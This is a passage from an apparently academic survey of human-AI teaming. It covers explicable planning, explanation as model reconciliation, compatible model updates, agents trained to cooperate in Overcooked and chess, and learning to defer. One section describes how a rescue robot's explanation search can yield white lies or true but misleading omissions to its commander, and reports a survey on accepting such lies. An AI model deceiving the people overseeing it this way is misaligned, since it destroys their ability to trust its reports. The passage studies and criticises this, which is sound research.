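The designer still has to decide how many minutes a unit of distance is worth. At 10 minutes, clearing the debris scores 18.5 and the gap scores 14, so the robot goes through the gap. At 30 minutes, clearing the debris scores 23.5 and the gap scores 30, so the robot clears the debris. The two options score the same at about 18 minutes.

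Kulkarni and colleagues learned this conversion from people's judgements. They combined the measure above with two others. One compares how each action makes the next one possible, and the other compares the states the plan passes through. They trained a model to predict what share of a plan's actions people would find explicable. In a simulated driving task, ten people rated the resulting plans as more explicable than the most efficient plans on all 13 test problems, and on seven of these the explicable plan was less efficient. In a second test, the most efficient plan had a delivery robot carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray. Nine people gave higher ratings to plans in which the robot made separate trips.

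These ratings show that the plans seemed less odd, but they don't show that people worked better with the machine. The drivers' expectations also came from a majority vote. All 20 people who answered a questionnaire wanted the car to signal before changing lanes, but the researchers left out two questions on which respondents disagreed. A car built this way could still surprise a passenger whose expectations differ from the majority's.

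### Movement that reveals a goal

The commander knows where the robot is going and is surprised only by its route, but someone standing near the robot may not know its destination. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which helps an observer who doesn't know the goal to infer it early. Experiments in the paper confirmed that the two can conflict.

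A robot starts at one end of a ten-metre hall, midway between two doors that are four metres apart at the other end, and heads for the left one. An observer initially considers both doors equally likely and assumes noisy rationality, with $\beta = 1$ and distances in metres. If the robot drives straight towards the left door, the observer gives that door a probability of only 0.58 when the robot is three metres down the hall. The probability is low because a robot bound for the right door would have added just 0.33 metres to its journey by moving this way. If the robot instead swings out so that it is half a metre further left than the door at that stage, the probability is 0.79. The swing adds about 0.7 metres to the journey.

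Exaggerating a robot's motion makes its goal clearer only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far a path could stray from what an observer would expect. People found the goal easier to read when the path stayed within that limit, but paths beyond it confused them and made them less confident about what the robot intended. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task that people shared with a robot, and found improvements in task performance, trust and comfort.

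Kulkarni and colleagues point out that planning around people's expectations is easier for movement than for whole tasks. Almost everyone expects a moving object to take a fairly straight line, but people share no such expectation about how a robot should search a building.

### Correcting the commander's map

When the expected plan costs too much, the robot can carry out its best plan and change the commander's expectations instead. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argue that earlier planning systems explained themselves in a kind of soliloquy, justifying a plan by a model that the listener didn't share. In their method, the machine looks for the smallest set of corrections, $\mathcal{E}$, that makes its plan look best to the person:

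$$\min |\mathcal{E}| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi, M_h^R + \mathcal{E}) = C^*(M_h^R + \mathcal{E})$$

Here $M_h^R + \mathcal{E}$ is the person's model of the machine after the corrections. $C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of the plan $\pi$ in a model $M$, and $C^*(M)$ is the cost of the best plan in that model. The search starts from the person's model and changes one fact at a time to match the machine's model.

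To explain why it is going through the gap, the robot first checks whether correcting one error on the commander's map is enough. If it mentions only the gap, the commander sees a new six-minute route but still thinks a four-minute route is open. If it mentions only the debris, the commander expects the robot to use the side corridor. With both corrections, the gap becomes the best route on the commander's map, so the smallest explanation has two parts. The robot can leave out any other changes to the building, even if there are dozens.

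If the robot corrected only the commander's beliefs about its own route, it would mention only the gap. That would show that the plan could work, but not why it was better than taking the short corridor. A good explanation of a plan often has to include facts about the alternatives.

### Combining the two

The robot can also choose its plan and its explanation together. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, describe a planner that minimises

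$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha\,\left(C(\pi, M^R) - C^*(M^R)\right)$$

while making sure that the plan looks best to the person after the corrections. The first term counts the corrections and the second measures how much worse the plan is than the machine's best one. The number $\alpha$ sets how many corrections the machine will make to save one unit of cost.

If the commander sees only which corridor the rescue robot takes, clearing the debris needs no corrections, but it takes 10 minutes longer than the best route. Taking the side corridor adds 3 minutes and needs one correction, about the debris. Going through the gap adds no time but needs two corrections.

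| Option | Score | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the debris | $10\alpha$ | **1.0** | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Side corridor, one correction | $1 + 3\alpha$ | 1.3 | **1.6** | 2.5 |
| Gap, two corrections | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | **2.0** |

The plan with the lowest score is best. That is clearing the debris when $\alpha$ is below 1/7, the side corridor when it is between 1/7 and 1/3, and the gap when it is above 1/3. A low $\alpha$ suits a poor radio link or a commander directing several teams at once, while a high one makes sense when the injured need help urgently.

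Chakraborti and colleagues demonstrated the planner on a real robot in a similar search. With a low $\alpha$, the robot cleared rubble and gave one correction. With a high $\alpha$, it took its best route and gave three corrections. Even the plan closest to expectations needed a correction, because the path the commander expected no longer existed.

The search can be slow because every possible set of corrections creates a new planning problem. Ten differences between the two models give 1,024 possible sets. On standard test problems with two differences, the planner took between 1 and 45 seconds. With ten, it took between 53 seconds and 93 minutes, which would be far too long in a rescue. The planner does not have to repeat the search when $\alpha$ changes, so it can do some of the work in advance.

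### How people respond to the explanations

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that are the main test of these methods with people. In the first, 22 students took the robot's place. Each explained 12 routes to an imagined teammate by marking corrections on the teammate's faulty map. Twelve students had only to show that the route was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were also told to use as little information as they needed, and they mostly marked the fewest corrections that were enough.

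Kambhampati later cited this work as showing that people exchange the kinds of explanation his group's algorithms compute. That is fair, but the smallest explanations came mainly from people told to be brief. The others may have marked everything because the maps were small and they had no time limit. Participants were more confident that corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some compared the cost of the chosen route with the alternatives, which listeners would have to work out themselves if they were given only a list of corrections.

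In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw a robot's route on a possibly outdated map and had to decide whether it was the best route or merely one that worked. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. After an explanation, participants chose correctly in the great majority of cases. They could also generally tell when an explanation showed only that a route would work. Most said they had come to trust the robot more.

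Participants asked for explanations much less often when the robot took the route they would expect, but they still asked for one about a third of the time. The penalty for a wrong answer encouraged caution, and people can't always see that a route is the shortest even when their map is correct. Their requests fell into two clusters, with some people asking far more readily than others, so a single value of $\alpha$ would suit few of them. The experiment had no separate group that judged the same routes without explanations, so it shows that people can use these corrections, but not how much the corrections improve their decisions.

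Several sets of corrections can tie for the smallest explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes a study in which users valued some of these sets more than others, although they were equivalent in theory, so counting corrections misses something that matters to people.

### When the machine does not know what the person believes

All these calculations assume that the robot knows exactly what is on the commander's map. This is reasonable at the start of a rescue, when both have the same map, but less so as the commander hears from other teams. The calculations also assume that the commander can find the best route on the map as reliably as a computer, which the second experiment gives reason to doubt.

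If the robot is unsure what the commander knows, it can keep a set of possible models of the commander. Kambhampati describes two kinds of explanation for this case. A conformant explanation works for every model in the set, and a conditional one depends on which model turns out to be right. Suppose another team may already have told the commander about the gap. In a conformant explanation, the robot mentions both the debris and the gap regardless. In a conditional one, it could ask whether the commander knows about the gap and mention it only if the answer is no. If both answers are equally likely, asking saves half a correction on average, so the question is worth asking only if it takes less of the commander's attention than half a correction would.

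The same methods apply when several people are watching, each with a different map. A conformant explanation gives them all the same message, though some will hear things they already know. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that both the original and conformant methods cover only the best plans in classical planning, where the outcome of every action is certain. Moving real debris doesn't fit that assumption, because the debris may be heavier than it looks.

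Other researchers have tried to learn people's expectations from examples instead of writing out a full model. The machine then only needs to predict whether someone will find a plan odd. This works for choosing explicable plans, but it doesn't directly identify which mistaken belief the machine should correct.

### Updates that break what users have learned

Updating the machine can also make a person's model of it out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, where the doctor still trusts it.

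Bansal and colleagues tested this with an online game in which workers judged whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin gave recommendations that were right 80% of the time. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could also pay for a perfect answer, but then earned nothing for that object. Always accepting would earn nothing on average, so the only way to make money was to learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares.

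Halfway through the game's 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% for some workers. Some of them got a version that made errors only where the old one had, and their results improved. Others got a version that made errors in new places, and they did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

A worker who knows all the errors of the 80% version accepts only its correct recommendations and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the new version's errors all fall among the objects on which this worker has learned to trust Marvin. Out of every 100 recommendations, the worker still accepts 80, but now 65 of those are right and 15 are wrong. The average falls to 0.2 cents, even though Marvin has improved. If the new version had instead made only some of the old errors, the worker would have kept earning 3.2 cents without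 noticing any change.

Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. They trained pairs of ordinary classifiers, the first on 200 examples and the second on 5,000, to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The second was always more accurate, but compatibility ranged from only 40% to 76%. Their remedy is to retrain with

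$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D$$

where $L$ is the usual penalty for errors, $D$ is an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right, and $\lambda_c$ sets its weight. Developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could cost much more.

One penalty may not suit every user, because people see different cases and learn different things from them. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users' cases, with mixed results. In one test, the same version improved the trade-off by 72% for one group and worsened it by 21% for another.

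Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest that a robot with new abilities might also keep mostly to its old behaviour and reveal a few of the changes at a time. In their formula, this means starting with a low $\alpha$.

### The same search can lead to a false belief

Model reconciliation allows only corrections that agree with the machine's own model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that without this rule, the same search can produce white lies. Suppose the rescue robot goes through the gap and tells the commander that this route takes three minutes, when it takes six. The gap now looks faster than the four-minute corridor on the commander's map, so one false correction has replaced two true ones. In the formula that combines plans and explanations, the lie scores 1, which beats every honest option in the table whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.1. A robot could tell this lie without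 bad intentions, just by trying to save time and words.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 online workers about hypothetical rescues in which a false statement would help the team. In one, a rescuer could explain a puzzling route by listing several piles of rubble or by falsely saying that a single door was blocked. One group of workers imagined lying to a human teammate, another judged a robot that lied to a human, and the third imagined lying to a robot.

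White lies to explain a route had fairly broad support among participants, with about 60% in favour when the teammate hearing the lie was a robot. When participants learned that the teammate would find out, they no longer supported these lies unless the teammate was a robot. They were more divided over falsely reporting that an area had already been searched in order to steer a teammate elsewhere, and the risk of discovery made little difference to their views.

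Many were also willing to accept a true explanation that had played no part in choosing the route, such as a general statement that two parts of the building didn't connect. Only 15% opposed this when the teammate was human.

The survey is weak evidence that commanders would accept such lies from a robot. The rescues were imaginary, and no participant was asked to imagine being the person deceived. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also compare the problem with medicine, where support for deceiving patients has fallen over time. A placebo works only while patients trust their doctors, and they trust them less as the practice becomes known. A commander who had caught the robot in one lie would likewise have reason to doubt its next correction, even if it were true.

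A ban on false corrections would stop the three-minute lie, but the robot could still take the side corridor and mention only the debris. Everything it said would be true, but the commander would wrongly believe it had taken the fastest route.

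## Training agents to act alongside people

The rescue robot chose its route using a model of the commander that its designers had written fact by fact. This approach suits slow tasks with few surprises. When two players share a small space and react to each other several times a second, designers usually train the machine by reinforcement learning instead, letting it practise with a partner until it does the task well. This takes millions of steps, too many for real people, so a simulated partner has to take their place, much as simulated users do when developers train chat assistants. Researchers disagree about what makes a good simulated partner, especially whether it has to be based on recordings of people.

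### Why cooperation differs from competition

The easiest training partner to obtain for an agent is a copy of itself. Training with such copies, called self-play, has produced programs that do very well against human experts at Go, StarCraft and other games, although the programs never played with a human in training. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that self-play worked in these games because they were competitive.

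In two small games, the agent moves first and the person second, and the agent assumes that the person will play perfectly. The first game is zero-sum, so whatever the agent gains, the person loses. The agent chooses the branch where it expects 3 points, and if the person makes a mistake, it gets 7 instead. In the second game, both players receive the same reward. The agent chooses the branch where a perfect partner would earn them 8 points, but the person makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst possible result.

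In a zero-sum game, planning for a perfect opponent guarantees the agent a minimum score. In a shared-reward game, planning for a perfect partner guarantees nothing, so the agent needs to know how often its partner makes mistakes. Suppose the other branch of the second game would have paid 5 whatever the person did. If the person errs with probability $e$, the riskier branch is worth on average

$$8(1-e) + 1 \cdot e = 8 - 7e$$

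This is more than 5 only when $e$ is below 3/7, or about 43%. A noisy-rationality model of the person would at least give the agent an estimate of $e$. In self-play, the agent learns only how often copies of itself err, and by the end of training they rarely do.

Copies can also settle on a private code. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. The agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would have understood straight away. Teams of people and AI have done well in some video games, but Carroll and colleagues suspect this is due more to the AI players' individual skill than to coordination.

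### Practising with an imitation of a person

To test their argument, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. At each step, a cook can move one square, stand still or use whatever is in front of them.

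The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and kept between 12 and 17 games for each of five kitchens. They split the recordings into two halves and trained a neural network on each half to imitate the players' next moves. They then used reinforcement learning to train a new agent alongside one of these imitations, and saved the other to test the agent with a partner it had not trained with. In most kitchens the agent began with self-play and gradually switched to playing with the imitation, because an agent that started with a competent partner tended to leave all the work to it.

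Finally, 60 people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Some played with the agent trained on the imitation, others with an agent trained by self-play, and the rest with an agent from a group of three that had practised with each other.

With the held-out imitation as their partner, the agents that had practised only with other agents scored far less than they did with their own kind, and the agent trained on an imitation did much better than they did. With real people, the results depended on the kitchen:

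| Kitchen | What makes it hard | How the imitation-trained agent did with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide | Better than the other agents and than two people |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | The same, but only from one of the two starting positions |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to walk round in the same direction | Better than the other agents and than two people |
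| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make a soup alone | About level with the best other agent |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter is quicker than carrying them round | About level with the best other agent |

In the last two kitchens, the imitation was a poor model of real players, so the agent trained on it learned to expect the wrong behavior.

In the Coordination Ring layout, the agents trained without human data usually acted as if everyone would walk one particular way round, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The imitation-trained agent had learned from its practice both to lead and to follow. It kept to the shorter path when fetching a soup, but when carrying onions it tended to follow the route the person had chosen.

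Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, later measured how badly such habits work with unfamiliar partners. In the same kitchen, self-play agents averaged 287 points with copies of themselves and 41 with agents trained separately by the same method. The score fell because the agents had learned different habits, not because any of them was a poor player.

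### Where the human model helped less

The imitation-trained agent's advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always delivered soup by the same path, even if someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of its way. The simulated partner couldn't learn this. The scores therefore don't fully reflect the extra work people did to accommodate an inflexible partner.

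The advantage over self-play also depends on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games, many because the player had mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what it would do. When they put the uncooperative games back, the imitation-trained agent still clearly beat the agent from the group of three, but its lead over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

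A second result shows that an inaccurate model of a partner can lead to failure. In two of the kitchens, Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner, which searches for the best sequence of actions given a model of its partner. The test partner was an imitation of a human player. With an exact model of that partner, the planner did much better than one that expected an optimal partner. With a second imitation as its model, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing, even though both imitations came from the same pool of recordings. This happened partly because the researchers had removed all randomness from the players to keep the search manageable, so two players who blocked each other stayed stuck.

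Carroll and colleagues also acknowledged that practising with an imitation might help only because its behaviour is more varied than a self-play agent's, not because it resembles people. They thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out, and suggested training one agent on many different kitchens to see whether self-play would then produce habits that people share.

### Practising with a crowd of artificial partners

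Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, took up the idea that variety among training partners matters. In their method, fictitious co-play, they first train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point so that they develop different habits. They save three versions of each agent: one before training, one at half its final score, and one at the end. This gives 96 partners ranging from unskilled to expert. A new agent then practises with all of them. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent must do all the adapting.

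Practicing with partners of varied skill was essential. The agent and a model imitating a human player made 10.6 deliveries per game, but only 4.7 when Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained partners from the agent's practice. Increasing the number of self-play agents it practiced with from 4 to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, and adding more hardly helped.

In a study with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with an agent trained on an imitation of people. Participants also preferred it as a partner, though this result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). It may have succeeded partly because it used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

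The human-data agent had little to learn from, so this result is weaker evidence for doing without human data than it looks. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues kept, and set half of their data aside for testing.

Three years later, *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported a different ranking from a study with 80 people. The study compared both approaches in Counter Circuit and in a harder version where the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The researchers also introduced a new way to produce partners. One network compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that capture the player's style, and a second network turns any such set of numbers into a player. By choosing new numbers, the researchers can generate as many partners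 as they need, including blends of styles that no recorded player had. To make the partners more human, they adjusted the networks using recordings of people and then chose numbers close to the average for those recordings.

| What the agent practised with | Counter Circuit | Harder kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play partners | 26 | 34 |
| Partners trained to be as varied as possible | 76 | 64 |
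| An imitation of people | 54 | 85 |
| Partners generated from the varied ones | 81 | 88 |
| Generated partners, adjusted to human data | 91 | 93 |

The scores are averages from play with real people. The plain imitation scored higher than fictitious co-play in both kitchens. In the harder one, it also beat every artificial population that Liang and colleagues used directly, though it was based on only 38 short recordings of people in that kitchen. Their version of fictitious co-play had 8 self-play agents instead of 32, but in earlier tests by Strouse and colleagues, that reduction lowered deliveries only from 10.6 to 9.1, so it probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

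The results don't show that human data is necessary. In the harder kitchen, an agent trained with partners generated without human data scored 88, and the best agent's lead over the plain imitation was not significant (p = 0.43). Human data seems most useful when the artificial partners don't do something that people do. One population of partners never learned to use tomatoes, and the agent trained on it directly scored 27, while the agent trained on it through the generator scored 35.

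Recordings of people can also help train agents without the agents imitating them. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points, loses some by changing speed, gains 50 by crossing first and does badly in a collision. The researchers compared smooth and bad crossings across 3,456 encounters. In the smooth ones, it was clear early who would go first, one player pressed ahead while the other gave way, and the player with the better starting position usually had priority.

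Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into a language model's instructions, then trained a smaller, faster program to make the same decisions. Paired with a person, this program scored 43% more than two people did. The principles account for only part of the gain, because a version simply told to put avoiding collisions first also scored about 28% more than two people. Programs that imitated the recorded players did worse than the one with the principles, and a program that imitated only the best crossings did worse still, apparently because it never learned to recover from a bad start. But Yang and colleagues compared the imitating programs only in games between programs, so it is unclear how they would have done with people.

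### Practising in many kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They wrote a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ different workable kitchens. They trained an agent in these kitchens for 3 billion steps with only itself as a partner, and kept the five standard kitchens out of its training.

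An agent that practises in one kitchen can succeed by memorising movements, such as walking to the third square from the left and pressing a button. These movements are useless in a new kitchen, so an agent that practises in many kitchens has to learn what the task involves. When Jha and colleagues tested agents trained in one kitchen in 100 new ones, the agents trained by fictitious co-play scored zero, as did those trained by E3T, a form of self-play that adds random actions to the partner's behaviour and teaches the agent to predict what the partner will do.

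Eighty people then played Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring with the agents. The many-kitchen agent had not trained in the test kitchen, while the fictitious co-play and E3T agents had. It still scored higher than fictitious co-play, though lower than E3T. People found the many-kitchen agent more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them less often.

Jha and colleagues think the lower score and the higher ratings have the same cause. An agent that gets out of the way and fits in with a person's plan loses points whenever the plan is bad. If they are right, the score alone is a poor measure of a partner, and designers have to decide how far the agent should go along with a person's mistakes.

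These results support the objection that Carroll and colleagues raised against their own work, since self-play can produce a decent partner for people if the surroundings vary enough. Kang and colleagues get this effect without changing the kitchen. They penalise the practice partners for entering certain states, such as standing on a particular square, so that the partners have to find other ways of doing the job. The method tends to avoid blocking anything essential, like the place where the plates are. In tests with 40 people, the resulting agent scored highest in all five standard kitchens, ahead of fictitious co-play, E3T, the many-kitchen agent and an agent trained with generated partners. It had practised for 30 million steps, a hundredth as many as the many-kitchen agent.

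### A partner model that nobody wrote

Jha and colleagues tried varying both the partner and the kitchen, without much success. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) made this work with a method they call cross-environment co-play, which gives the agent a second thing to learn.

They first train a set of partners by self-play across many kitchens and save each one early, midway and late in training, as in fictitious co-play. The new agent then practises with six of these partners at all three stages, again in many kitchens. Its policy $\pi_c$ should maximise

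$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\,\pi_p}\left[S(\pi_c, \pi_p; m)\right] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\right]$$

The first term is the pair's average score $S$ over randomly chosen kitchens $m$ and partners $\pi_p$. The second penalizes the agent for failing to predict the kitchen's next state, $s_{t+1}$, from its own action $a_t$ and its internal summary of the game so far, $z_t$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much this penalty counts.

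The next state depends on both the agent's action and the partner's, so the agent can't predict it well without anticipating what the partner will do. The penalty before weighting is about 0.1 if the agent gives the true next state a probability of 0.9, and about 0.7 if the probability is 0.5. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, the agent coordinated less well with unfamiliar partners.

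In a study with 73 people, each person played in either the Counter Circuit or the Coordination Ring kitchen with six agents. The new agent had never trained in either kitchen, but it scored significantly higher than the other five, which included fictitious co-play and the many-kitchen agent. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to identify from $z_t$ whether the agent's current partner came from early, midway or late in training. The classifier did better than chance, and it improved as the agent saw more of its partner during the game. The same test on the many-kitchen agent found no such pattern. The researchers had not built into the new agent any information that partners differ in skill, or any dedicated place to record it.

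The classifier also worked to some extent on people. Participants it placed in the "late" group reported the most experience with *Overcooked* on average, though Zhang and colleagues describe the match as loose.

A classifier can find information that an agent never uses, so the agent's behaviour is important evidence. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion, the nearest pot has one onion and another pot has two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the nearest pot, where the partner is likely to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to fill the other pot, which gets at least one soup cooking. In all five standard kitchens, its choices varied with the partner's level of training by more than chance would explain. A stronger test would be to alter the part of $z_t$ that carries the skill estimate and see whether the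 agent's choices change.

This blurs the line between systems with an explicit user model and systems with only built-in assumptions. The rescue robot has an explicit model, the commander's map, which an engineer can open and correct. A self-play agent has only a built-in assumption that its partner is like itself. The agent trained by Zhang and colleagues estimates something about each new partner and seems to act on it, so in practice it has a user model. But its designers didn't write that model, and they can read it only with a separate classifier, and only for traits they thought to test and had labelled examples of. "Explicit" and "implicit" therefore better describe how easily people can inspect and correct a user model than whether a system has one, and a survey that counts only explicit models will miss systems like this.

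Designers can still influence what such a model contains, as Zhang and colleagues did through the prediction task. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) rewards an agent for developing skills that stay consistent across similar partners and distinct across different ones, and reports gains with simulated partners and imitations of people.

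The study doesn't settle whether human data is needed. The five agents that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison didn't include E3T, and none had trained on recordings of people. Kang and colleagues also didn't include an agent trained directly on an imitation of people. Training with artificial partners is clearly enough to produce an agent that people can work with in these kitchens, but the latest methods haven't been compared with a good agent trained on human data in a kitchen as hard as the one with two soups.

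All these methods also need a score that captures what people want, and more variety can't remove that need. In *Overcooked*, the game supplies the score. Strouse and colleagues warn that an agent trained without human data may be a poor partner if the score fits badly with how people approach a task.

### Chess engines for weaker partners

Chess has plenty of recorded human games, and its best programs are far stronger than any human player. A program trained only to win is of limited use for predicting an ordinary player's moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of models each trained to predict the moves of players at one rating, a measure of playing strength. Maia's design comes from AlphaZero but leaves out the search through future moves. Adding search, which makes a program play better, made Maia's predictions of human moves less accurate.

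The Maia chess models were least accurate when the one trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100. It was still right 46% of the time, though a chess position often has about 30 legal moves. That equalled the best result that the strong engines Stockfish and Leela achieved at any level. Each Maia model became gradually less accurate as players' ratings moved away from those it had trained on, which suggests that it had learned something specific to that level.

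*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate models with one that accounts for both players' ratings. It predicted moves better than the original 1100 and 1900 models for almost every pairing of player strengths. All the models still predict bad moves less accurately than good ones, because people's mistakes are more random. This is a drawback for a coach or partner, who would benefit most from knowing when a player is about to make a mistake.

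Playing well with a weaker partner is a different task from predicting their moves. Suppose a strong engine and a weaker partner take turns choosing moves for White. A sacrifice wins if the partner then finds two difficult moves, and loses otherwise. If the partner has a 60% chance of finding each move, the sacrifice wins 36% of the time. The engine should instead choose a quiet move that wins 55% of the time, even though the sacrifice would always win if the engine were playing alone.

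*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) tested this idea in two collaborative forms of chess. Traditional engines, which look for near-perfect moves, were inadequate partners for weaker engines. The paper introduced three ways to build engines that allow for a weaker partner. In the collaborative games, these engines did better than a leading engine based on AlphaZero, despite being weaker at ordinary chess. Unlike the people in Cramped Room, however, the weaker engines had no chance to learn a strong partner's habits and work around them.

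## Dividing work by complementary strengths

When a person and a machine divide up separate cases, such as X-rays or loan applications, a machine that is weaker on its own can be the better partner, as in collaborative chess. The person can take some of the cases, so it matters which ones the machine gets right as well as how many.

### Why the most accurate model may not be the best partner

Suppose that 70 of every 100 cases are of type 1 and 30 are of type 2. A person gets 80% of each type right, and a developer has two models to choose from:

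| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Right out of 100, alone | Right out of 100, with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 81 | 87 |
| Model B | 84% | 84% | 84 | 84 |

Working alone, Model A gets 63 type 1 cases and 18 type 2 cases right. If it passes the type 2 cases to the person, who gets 24 of them right, the total rises from 81 to 87. Model B does better than the person on both types, so passing cases on would not raise its total. A developer who chose Model B because it is more accurate alone would end up with the worse team.

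The figure of 87 assumes perfect routing, meaning that the system always identifies a case's type correctly. If it does so with probability $q$, the team with Model A gets $74 + 13q$ cases right. When $q$ is 80%, that is 84.4, barely more than Model B. When $q$ is below about 77%, Model B is the better choice.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, made the same argument for a team in which the person does the routing. The person sees the model's recommendation and its confidence, and either accepts the recommendation or solves the case from scratch. A correct decision earns 1 point, a mistake costs $\beta$, and solving the case costs a further $\lambda$ in effort. If the person solves cases correctly with probability $a$, accepting is the better choice when the model's confidence is at least

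$$a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

For a person who never errs, with $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.75. Below it, the person ignores the recommendation, so it makes no difference whether the model was right. It is therefore fine for the model to get worse on those cases if this makes it more accurate on the ones where the person will follow it.

Bansal and colleagues then trained models to maximise the team's expected score instead of the models' own accuracy. On artificial data designed to illustrate the argument, a simple model's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, while the team's actual score rose from 0.59 to 0.65. On four real datasets, covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the expected score mostly rose but the actual score fell every time. The expected score depends on the model's confidence, so it can rise when confidence increases on answers that were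 already correct, even if the number of correct decisions doesn't.

These experiments used a formula in place of human users. The argument holds in principle, but the results don't show that developers can apply it by training on the team's expected score.

### Learning when to defer

Real cases don't arrive labelled by type, so the system has to work out for itself which ones to pass on. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this learning to defer. The system has two parts. A classifier, $h$, gives an answer, and a rejector, $r$, equals 1 when the system passes the case to the person and 0 when it doesn't. If $m$ is the person's answer and $y$ the correct one, training should minimise

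$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{1}[h(x) \neq y] + r(x)\,\mathbb{1}[m \neq y]\big]$$

where $x$ is the case and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The loss counts a mistake in the same way whoever makes it.

This version of the formula comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, who also derived the best possible rule. The system should defer when

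$$P(m = y \mid x) \;\geq\; \max_k P(y = k \mid x)$$

The system should pass a case to the person when the person's answer is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

Earlier systems handed a case to a person whenever the model was unsure. Madras and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that the person is equally reliable on every case. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse, the model should give its own answer despite its uncertainty.

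The rule can also take the person's time into account. If the model has a 60% chance of being right and the doctor has a 70% chance, the system should defer to the doctor. But if the designers decide that interrupting the doctor is as bad as a 15% chance of an error, the system should keep the case.

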